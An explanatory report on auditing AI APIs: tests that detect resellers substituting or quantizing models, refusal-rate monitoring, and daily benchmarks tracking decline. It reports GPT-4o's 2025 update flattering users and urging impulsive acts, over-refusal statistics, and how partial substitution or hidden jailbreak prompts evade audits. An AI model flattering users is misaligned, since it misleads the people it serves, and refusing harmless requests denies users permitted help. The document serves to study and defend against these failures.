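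Cai and colleagues examined what other text-only methods miss. Earlier classifiers identified which of several models wrote a text about 98% of the time, and told larger and smaller models in the same series apart about 80% of the time. Such classifiers were right only about 50% of the time on original and quantized versions of the same model, which is no better than guessing. Providers can also hide a substitute by using it for only some requests. For the larger Llama models, Model Equality Testing lost statistical power as the quantized version's share of the answers fell to a fifth.

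### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing repeatedly sends the same odd prompts, which a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. Its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT, so the requests resemble ordinary traffic.

The observer also runs a local copy of the model, which answers each prompt 100 times. The local copy then scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, it ranks every token it could have chosen at that point, with 1 for the most likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up of predictable tokens scores close to zero. The observer then calculates where the endpoint's answer falls among the local ones:

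$$r=\frac{(\text{local scores below it})+U\times(\text{local scores equal to it})}{100}$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers and is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Over many prompts, the values of $r$ should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's model picks unlikely tokens more often than the local copy does, the values cluster near 1.

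To measure the unevenness, the observer sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest. With $r_{(k)}$ as the $k$th smallest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The sum adds up the squared gaps between the sorted values and perfectly even spacing.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over these shares. Each test could send 100 requests to the endpoint. An average near 0.05, the false alarm rate, means that the test detected nothing.

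| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization, three models | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization, three models | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, two models | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Hidden jailbreak prompts were easy to detect, perhaps because the experiment used three well-known ones that give the model a new persona. A subtler instruction might be harder to detect. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

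To test whether fine-tuning could be detected, the researchers trained two models with LoRA on 500 examples of either harmful questions and answers or harmless instructions. The rank-based test detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass through the data, so an auditor can't tell from an alarm whether the training was harmful. The test also had the highest power when the researchers replaced one model with another, using five open-weight models.

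On live endpoints, the two tests mostly gave similar results. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita as different from the local copy in at least 94% of trials. Their results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, where Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in every trial and the rank-based test did so in 19%. Hugging Face's software was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Restoring the space cut Model Equality Testing's alarm rate to 21%.

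### Closed models and their resellers

The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models. For closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, the only reference is an endpoint that the observer trusts, normally the developer's own. This is enough to check a reseller but not the developer. If OpenAI served a quantized GPT-6 to everyone, the reference would be quantized too, and an honest relay would match it. An outsider could then only look for changes over time, with methods such as logprob tracking or B3IT. Some relay customers can't collect a reference because developers don't sell in their country.

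The relay test by Miao and colleagues, which uses models' biased "random" choices, needs only text from the relay and the reference. It asks five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, each with a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The observer collects 1,000 answers per question from the reference once, for between 6 and 96 cents, and 50 per question from the relay at each audit. A chi-squared test then compares how often each option appears, giving one p-value $p_j$ per question. The Cauchy combination test merges the $J$ p-values into one:

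$$T=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

This preserves strong evidence from a single question. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, whereas their plain average would be 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four claimed models they examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time across honest and dishonest relays. In simulations with ten answers per question, it correctly identified the substitute 99.9% of the time, provided the observer already had answers from that substitute on file. Bruckner's test, which also relies on such preferences, is less accurate. With about 120 requests, and the threshold set so that false alarms and misses are equally common, each occurs 10.6% of the time.

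The bigger problem is false alarms about honest relays. A relay may add a system prompt or change the temperature without changing the model. When Miao and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash extra instructions about the style or format of its answers, their test rejected the genuine model in 99–100% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers rarely document these choices, so an audit that compares against a single reference setup can mistake them for model substitution.

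Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, try to avoid this by asking about obscure numerical facts. They keep only questions that the reference answers the same way under different prompts and settings. The answers can be wrong, since consistent mistakes also help identify a model. They then ask the reference again, measure how often it contradicts itself, and calculate an upper limit for that rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 1.3% of 224 questions, which gives a limit of about 4.4%. A relay fails if it disagrees with the reference too often for a rate at that limit to explain. One relay failed with a disagreement rate of 13.4%, and another passed with 5.4%.

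The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, with no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. It also raised no false alarms in 30 trials with altered prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. Model Equality Testing assumes that both sides use the same settings, so these trials put it at a disadvantage. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

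Partial substitution is still difficult to detect. With two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues could detect it 95% of the time only once a relay sent at least 15–34% of requests to a budget model, or 22–55% to one of similar class. A relay that diverted one request in ten could well go undetected.

### How often resellers substitute models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to closed models in places where the developers don't, and that don't disclose where they send requests. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, and audited eight models at each of three services. LLMmap, a program that identifies a model by comparing its answers with those of known models, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

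That figure is probably too high. In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which such a small open-weight model could hardly have done. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false alarm rate for LLMmap on three honest endpoints of their own, but Fang and colleagues got false alarms on five of 16.

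In one of the more convincing cases, a service's GPT-4o mini matched the cheaper Qwen2.5-7B, failed Model Equality Testing on both benchmarks and did much worse at mathematics. A correct match does not guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check at all three services, but there it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% at Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning to save money.

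In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) reported silent substitutions, lost conversation history and billing errors among ten commercial gateways. Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints at six relays, and six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. They also compared cheap and expensive tiers at seven relays. Endpoints advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 failed at five of the seven on the cheap tier and at one on the expensive tier. This is the best evidence that price affects whether a provider serves the model it names, because the relays and the advertised model were the same in both groups.

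The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It compared their answers to factual questions with fresh answers from the official endpoints, and flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and two of the ten that didn't (p = 0.07). In a repeat test of 35 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, seven combinations gained or lost a flag. Six relays were flagged both times. The researchers did not choose the relays at random, and either a substitute model or a hidden prompt could cause a flag, so neither this audit nor the earlier ones establish what share of resellers substitute models.

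Billing records are another clue. For identical requests, five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint. The relays may have added long hidden prompts, which could change the answers, or they may have inflated the count. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which, but at one relay they confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens.

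## Refusal rates as a sign of changed policy or safeguards

A provider can tighten a filter or change what a model may discuss without affecting the model's reply to "x". An observer can detect some of these changes by sending the same sensitive requests repeatedly and counting how many the system refuses. Refusals also indicate what has changed better than logprobs do, because each refusal concerns a particular subject. But systems refuse in many ways, and a refusal rate can change for reasons unrelated to policy.

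### How AI Watchman counts refusals

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a monitoring system that publishes its results on a website, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek's chat model and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that labels text as violent, sexual or otherwise harmful.

The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that Chinese censors often suppress. They sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories and chose up to ten Wikipedia pages for each topic, for a total of 3,121 different pages. They fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results, and machine-translated the pages into Chinese for DeepSeek.

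In each round, AI Watchman sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia's neutral style makes it more likely that a refusal is about the subject and not the wording. But few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia article, and a model that won't recite one may still discuss its subject. A round takes about ten days, so the system starts a new one every two weeks. Each round costs about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5.

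The software recognises refusals by error codes and set phrases. DeepSeek often returns an error with the message "Content Exists Risk". GPT-5 sometimes returns an error that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention, while GPT-4.1 refuses only in ordinary sentences, such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled a list of phrases for each model by reading its first round of answers, and GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list. If a model starts refusing in words that aren't on its list, its measured refusal rate will fall even though it refuses just as often.

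| System | Overall refusal rate | Rate on sensitive Chinese topics | Pages with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese text | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek, English text | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |

The last column counts pages that a system refused in some rounds but not in others. DeepSeek almost always treated a page the same way, whereas GPT-4.1 changed its response to 173 pages, nearly as many as it refused in a typical round. Most of the moderation endpoint's 92 pages probably changed because of a new version of the filter. The old version flagged 12 of the 3,774 items in a full round (a page counts as one item for each topic it belongs to), and the new version flagged 89 or 90 in every full round. A change of filter can therefore cause a large and lasting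 jump in the number of flagged items.

### Refusals that cite length and refusals without a "no"

In the first round, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals. The researchers cut those pages to 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. They counted pages that the model still refused as refusals. Length was still the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5% of GPT-5's.

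These refusals are hard to classify. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing its length and complexity, but it repeated more than 380 longer pages. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that the model was avoiding the subject, because its refusals vary from run to run. Counting every refusal that cites length as policy could make subjects with long articles look politically sensitive. GPT-4.1's most refused category was US political figures, led by Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, who all have very long Wikipedia pages. A fairer comparison would use equally long pages on uncontroversial subjects.

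The refusal count can also be too low. GPT-5 sometimes summarises a page, removes passages, or stops partway and asks whether to continue. AI Watchman doesn't count these answers as refusals, because identifying them reliably took too much manual work. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often than earlier models, and AI Watchman did measure lower rates, but part of the drop may come from GPT-5 withholding text in ways that the phrase list misses.

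*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on biology questions. It used 47 sets of three prompts, in which the task stayed the same but the risk rose from harmless to borderline to dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate research and weapons. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. On the dual-use prompts, nine of 18 models often expressed reservations and then partly helped, which a yes-or-no count of refusals can't record.

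A high refusal rate doesn't show that a safeguard works well, because the model may be refusing harmless prompts too. Weidener and Brkić measured how well models told risky prompts from harmless ones with Youden's $J$, which is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests.

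### Israel, abortion and Taiwan

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. News coverage of the war in Gaza was heavy at the time. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise.

In the round dated September 2, GPT-5 refused two of the ten pages about abortion, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". It had refused none before. About a week later, GPT-4.1 refused three. Texas legislators had been debating a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and passed it on September 3. OpenAI didn't announce any change in policy.

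Dai and colleagues then sent some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in the other 12 runs. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased.

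The reruns are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but weaker evidence that it had started recently, because nobody had run the pages 100 times in July. A model that refuses a page 75% of the time will still repeat it in one run in four, so a single earlier success could have been luck.

Timing alone can't connect either rise to politics. With 421 topics and constant news, some change in refusals will nearly always coincide with a relevant event. AI Watchman dates each answer by when its batch finished, so GPT-5 gave its abortion refusals before the Texas vote, though not necessarily before the debate. In those refusals it cited dosages and dangerous procedural details, which could point to a rule about medical safety. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may come from random variation or unrelated updates.

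Metaxa and Engler described both cases again in August 2026, more cautiously. They wrote that refusals about Israel "may have" increased substantially, and that GPT-5's refusals about abortion returned to their earlier level after a week. Such a brief rise could reflect a temporary measure, but chance would also produce one.

In February 2025, before regular monitoring began, DeepSeek refused to repeat information from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. In April it answered such a request with its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A phrase list would count the first response as a refusal and the second as an answer, although neither gave the user the requested text. The version that AI Watchman later monitored, DeepSeek-V3-0324, dates from March 2025, so a model update is one possible cause of the change.

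### False signals among 52 categories

Suppose a category has 40 pages and a model refuses each with a probability of 2.5%, independently of the others. It will refuse one page per round on average. The probability that it refuses four or more is

$$P(X\ge4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{40}{k}(0.025)^k(0.975)^{40-k}\approx0.017$$

In any one category, a rise from 2.5% to at least 10% would therefore happen by chance in about 1.7% of rounds. Across 52 such categories, that gives an average of about 0.9 false signals per round (52 × 0.017), and roughly 60% of rounds would have at least one. A stricter threshold for each category would reduce the number of false signals. Small categories need particular care. Abortion has only ten pages, so each refusal adds ten percentage points. At GPT-5's overall rate of 1.2%, two or more refusals among ten pages would occur about 0.6% of the time, which is unusual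 for one category but less so across 52.

The calculation assumes that every page has the same probability of refusal and that the results are independent. Repeating the same pages undermines this, because a model may refuse some of them every time and others never. If $p_i$ is the probability of refusal for page $i$, $\bar p$ the average over $n$ pages, and the results are otherwise independent, the variance of the count is

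$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The second term is zero when all pages are alike. If the model always refuses one page and never refuses the other 39, the two terms cancel and the count is one in every round, so any increase would be a real change. DeepSeek comes close to this case, so three extra refusals from DeepSeek are stronger evidence of a change than three from GPT-4.1.

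Results for related pages may also move together. If an update makes a model slightly more cautious about violence, the model could start refusing several pages about wars and crimes at once. This makes large jumps more common than the formula predicts, and they don't necessarily reflect a policy on any one subject. Ten rounds with the same 40 pages also provide less evidence than one round with 400 different pages.

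Missing data can create false signals too. DeepSeek's refusal rate for English text appeared to jump from 2.5% to 4.7% in the round of August 29, 2025. That round covered only 1,480 of the 3,774 items, and refusals had fallen from 96 to 69. The rate rose because the completed part contained a larger share of the pages that DeepSeek refuses. GPT-4.1's round of August 18, the starting point for the reported rise on Israel, was also incomplete, with 2,650 items. If some of the missing pages were about Israel, part of that rise could have the same explanation. Comparing only the pages that appear in both rounds would avoid the problem.

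Repeating every page 15 to 25 times, as Metaxa and Engler recommend, would give each page its own reliable baseline, but it would raise the cost of monitoring all three models weekly from $11,180–$14,300 a year to $168,000–$358,000. A cheaper approach is to run every page once and repeat only the pages whose results change, plus a few controls. At AI Watchman's prices, sending an average page to GPT-4.1 100 times costs less than $2. A small set of sensitive pages could be repeated from the start to provide a baseline for later changes.

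### Daily monitoring of the 2024 US election

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) collected answers almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024, which let them date changes more precisely. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked 12 models each question in 22 versions, some of which added details about the user, such as "I am a Democrat". They also asked a few unrelated benchmark questions. The project cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google.

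Researchers in one study separated questions whose answers could change with the news from questions whose answers should not. If only the election answers change, the provider may have adjusted an election safeguard, but if the benchmark answers change too, a general update is more likely.

To compare answers of different kinds, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the cosine distance between each day's embedding $u$ and the average $v$ for that question over the whole period:

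$$d=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A sudden, lasting shift in this distance suggests that the system has changed.

The study found such shifts on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the October 2 shift has a confirmed cause, OpenAI's move of GPT-4o to a newer version. The September 3 shift affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro. Two competitors are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day, especially as the researchers were using fixed, dated versions of some Claude models. A change in the researchers' own software could be responsible. They also switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3, though they don't link the two events.

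The study's setup distorted some results. GPT-4o with web search appeared to change in mid-October, when more of its answers reached the study's 128-token limit. An observer who finds the same change at several providers should check the monitoring software first.

The study is less informative about refusals themselves. Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate was the most trustworthy, competent or divisive, and used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers. They counted "other" and "unsure" as refusals, although "unsure" can be a reasonable answer to such questions. They also averaged the refusal rates over time, so the figures don't show when refusals rose or fell.

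The embeddings picked up changes that a count of refusal phrases would miss. On September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how the vote would split by income. The next day it declined again, but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

### What refusals could reveal about jailbreaks

A jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's own conversation, so it doesn't change the answers an outside observer receives. But if the provider patches the weakness, the observer may see the system begin to refuse harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak. If a filter has stopped working, its error codes may disappear while the model continues to refuse some requests in its own words. If the provider changes the system prompt in its app, refusals may change only in the app.

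All these patterns have innocent explanations. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, an outsider would have seen far fewer blocked requests, much as if the filter had partly failed. There is no documented case of outsiders discovering a jailbreak campaign from refusal rates. Providers are much better placed to detect one. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, the company keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

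Monitoring with Wikipedia pages would also miss many failures, because it mainly measures excessive caution. If a system stopped blocking dangerous requests, its answers to harmless ones could stay the same. A monitor should therefore include some requests that any safe system should refuse. Weidener and Brkić included 15 of these, and three models failed to refuse even these.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of whether models would write persuasive messages in favour of things like radicalisation. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without a jailbreak. The test compared different model versions, but repeating it on one endpoint could reveal a weakened safeguard. The observer's own requests might affect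 the results, though, since some of OpenAI's safety checks depend on an account's recent activity.

### Claude Fable 5's refusals and rerouting

A refusal count can completely miss a working safeguard. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when Claude Fable 5's filters block a developer's request, the response has the code HTTP 200, which normally means that a request succeeded, and a separate field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A monitor that looks only for error codes and apologetic phrases could therefore record no refusals. One that reads the extra fields gets better information than it would from most providers, because the response also names the filter responsible.

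With automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 and the task continues. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over. Anyone who counted only explicit refusals would have missed this difference.

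How often the filters appeared to act depended on the questions. Anthropic estimated at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, and Agents' Last Exam on about 35%. An average over many subjects can hide a filter that blocks almost everything in one of them. Vals AI, another tester, found that the filters blocked nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, but counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

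Refusal rates can also vary with the route used to reach a model. In a conference abstract, *RefusalBench* reports that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API than through other providers' APIs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 78 after allowing for similarities between answers from the same model. The abstract attributes the difference more to how users reach the models than to the models' weights. A monitor should therefore record the route, status code, reason for stopping and model that answered, as well as the text.

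Filters also differ between products. Claude Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Someone tracking whichever Anthropic model is newest would see refusals fall even if Fable 5's filters had not changed.

None of these records would have exposed Fable 5's hidden limit on help with building frontier language models, because the model still answered as itself. While the limit was hidden, an outsider could have detected it only by measuring the quality of the answers. When Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the filters. A refusal count could therefore have risen after the change in June, even though the restriction already existed and the company had become more open about it. By September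 2026, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 listed frontier model development among the subjects that could trigger a block.

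## Daily benchmarks, session logs and user complaints as signs of decline

A system can get worse without refusing anything. Outsiders can look for a decline by running the same tasks every day, analysing the session records that programming tools keep, or reading users' complaints. Four cases between April 2025 and April 2026 tested these methods. In three of them, the provider later published a detailed explanation, so readers can compare what outsiders noticed with what had actually happened.

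### GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users noticed this in ordinary conversations, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the chatbot was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

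OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an episode that lasted about five days. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone running daily probes would have seen at least three changes: new weights, a new system prompt and the return of the old weights.

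OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The new version had done well in tests before release, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. An observer who tracked only users' ratings would have recorded an improvement, while users' complaints suggested a decline. A person who rates one answer may enjoy the praise, and probably needs to see many answers, or other people's screenshots, to notice that everyone is getting it.

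User complaints could easily reveal this problem, because anyone could recognise it and the new version reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users within two days.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a much harder case, in which three faults overlapped. On August 5, the company began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour of August 31 it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

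The second fault began on August 25, when misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The third fault came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the hardware. The bug sometimes removed the most likely token from the list of candidates, so the model had to pick another, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

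Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a change made that day. It began fixing the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault appeared, and published its full explanation on September 17. The company's benchmarks had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

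A small daily benchmark would probably have missed the routing fault too. Suppose a model normally passes 58% of a set of coding tasks but fails every task sent to the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of the tasks would lower its score by about half a percentage point, and misrouting 16% would lower it by about nine points. The real drops would be smaller, because many misrouted tasks would still have succeeded, and even a nine-point drop is hard to detect with 50 tasks a day.

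The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Two users who disagreed about whether Claude had become worse could therefore both have described their own experience accurately.

Comparing hosts would have been more informative. Misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms. If an observer had sent enough identical tasks to Anthropic and Amazon on August 31, a difference would have pointed to Anthropic's servers rather than the model. Tests of resellers usually use the developer's own endpoint as the reference, but in this case that endpoint was faulty.

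### MarginLab's daily coding test, January 2026

Anthropic's explanation prompted MarginLab, an independent group, to start tracking Claude Code. According to MarginLab's description, quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the group runs Claude Code daily on selected tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of programming problems. It chose tasks that models are unlikely to have seen in training. It always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the best available model and adds no harness of its own. The test therefore covers the product that users get, but a lower score could come from the model, the harness or the servers.

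In January 2026 the tracker flagged a fall in the monthly pass rate from a baseline of 58% to 54%. Whether four points is a lot depends on the number of tasks. If the model passes each task independently with probability $p$, chance alone will keep the pass rate for $n$ tasks within this distance of $p$ about 95% of the time:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the pass rate, and 1.96 standard deviations on either side cover 95% of a normal distribution. For 50 tasks and a pass rate of 55%, the result is

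$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{50}}\approx0.138$$

or 13.8 percentage points, which is the threshold that MarginLab published for a single day. With a baseline of 58% it is 13.7 points, so an unchanged model could pass anywhere from 23 to 35 of the 50 tasks without setting off an alarm.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* also gives the thresholds for longer periods. They are lower than the formula allows:

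| Tasks | Published threshold | Formula, at 55% | False alarm rate at the published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | ±13.8 points | ±13.8 points | 5% |
| 350 (one week) | ±4.8 points | ±5.2 points | 7% |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.3 points | ±2.6 points | 8% |

Repeating the same tasks does not explain the mismatch. Repetition reduces random variation, as it does with AI Watchman's pages, but that would also lower the daily threshold.

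The fall in January exceeds either monthly threshold, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a decline. If the true baseline was 58%, a difference of four points or more over 1,400 tasks would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. But MarginLab had to estimate the baseline, and if it used 350 tasks, the uncertainty in that estimate would raise the threshold to 5.8 points and the fall would no longer be significant. Results from the same day may also be correlated, since they share a Claude Code release and server conditions, and checking the results every day creates more chances for a false alarm.

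A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. He did not say what the fault was or how much it had lowered performance.

This fault cannot account for a month-long fall. A drop of four percentage points over 1,400 tasks means 56 fewer passes than expected. The fault was live for at most three of the daily runs, which would normally produce about 87 passes out of 150. To explain the whole fall, 56 of those 87 would have had to fail, leaving a pass rate of 21% for three days. If the fault affected only two runs, the model would have had to fail almost every task in them. Such a collapse would have been obvious in the daily scores, but one commenter described a small, fluctuating drop. The fault also can't have affected scores before January 26.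 The tracker may have picked up some of its effect, but either something else lowered the scores earlier in the month or much of the fall was chance.

The same commenter argued that the scores did not look like the result of swapping models. If Anthropic had replaced Opus with the smaller Sonnet whenever its servers were busy, the scores should have dropped sharply to Sonnet's level at some times and recovered at others. MarginLab had no baseline for Sonnet, so nobody could check this directly. The argument is evidence against a swap that affects every request during busy periods, but not against diverting a few requests all the time, which would lower the average only slightly, much as the tracker recorded. The commenter thought updates to Claude Code or trials of different model versions were better explanations.

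On Hacker News, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, an earlier set of programming tasks, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's developer agreed there that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful. He estimated that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so he used a $200-a-month subscription. At those prices, the recommended 1,500 to 3,000 runs would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Even DailyBench, at $5 a day, was too expensive to continue after 40 days. The one-token test by Chauvin and colleagues is far cheaper but does not measure quality.

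Newer monitors try to get useful results from small samples. *GardenBench* (2026) is a cheap daily benchmark whose first trial ran from July 20 to 28, 2026. It recorded a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between July 26 and 27. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with the change causing the drop, but one slight dip in a nine-day trial could easily be random. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a test that accumulates evidence over time, as Stability Monitor does. The test raises alarms days after a change, by which time a fault like the one in January could be gone.

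### The session-log analysis of April 2026

Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer, including which tools the model used. A heavy user therefore has a record of how the model worked, not just whether it succeeded, and doesn't have to do anything extra to collect it.

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, used session logs in a GitHub issue about Claude Code's decline. According to VibeCodeHQ, she and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running more than 50 sessions at once on graphics drivers and other low-level software. The analysis, which Claude produced from the logs, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. It is also available as Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

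| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

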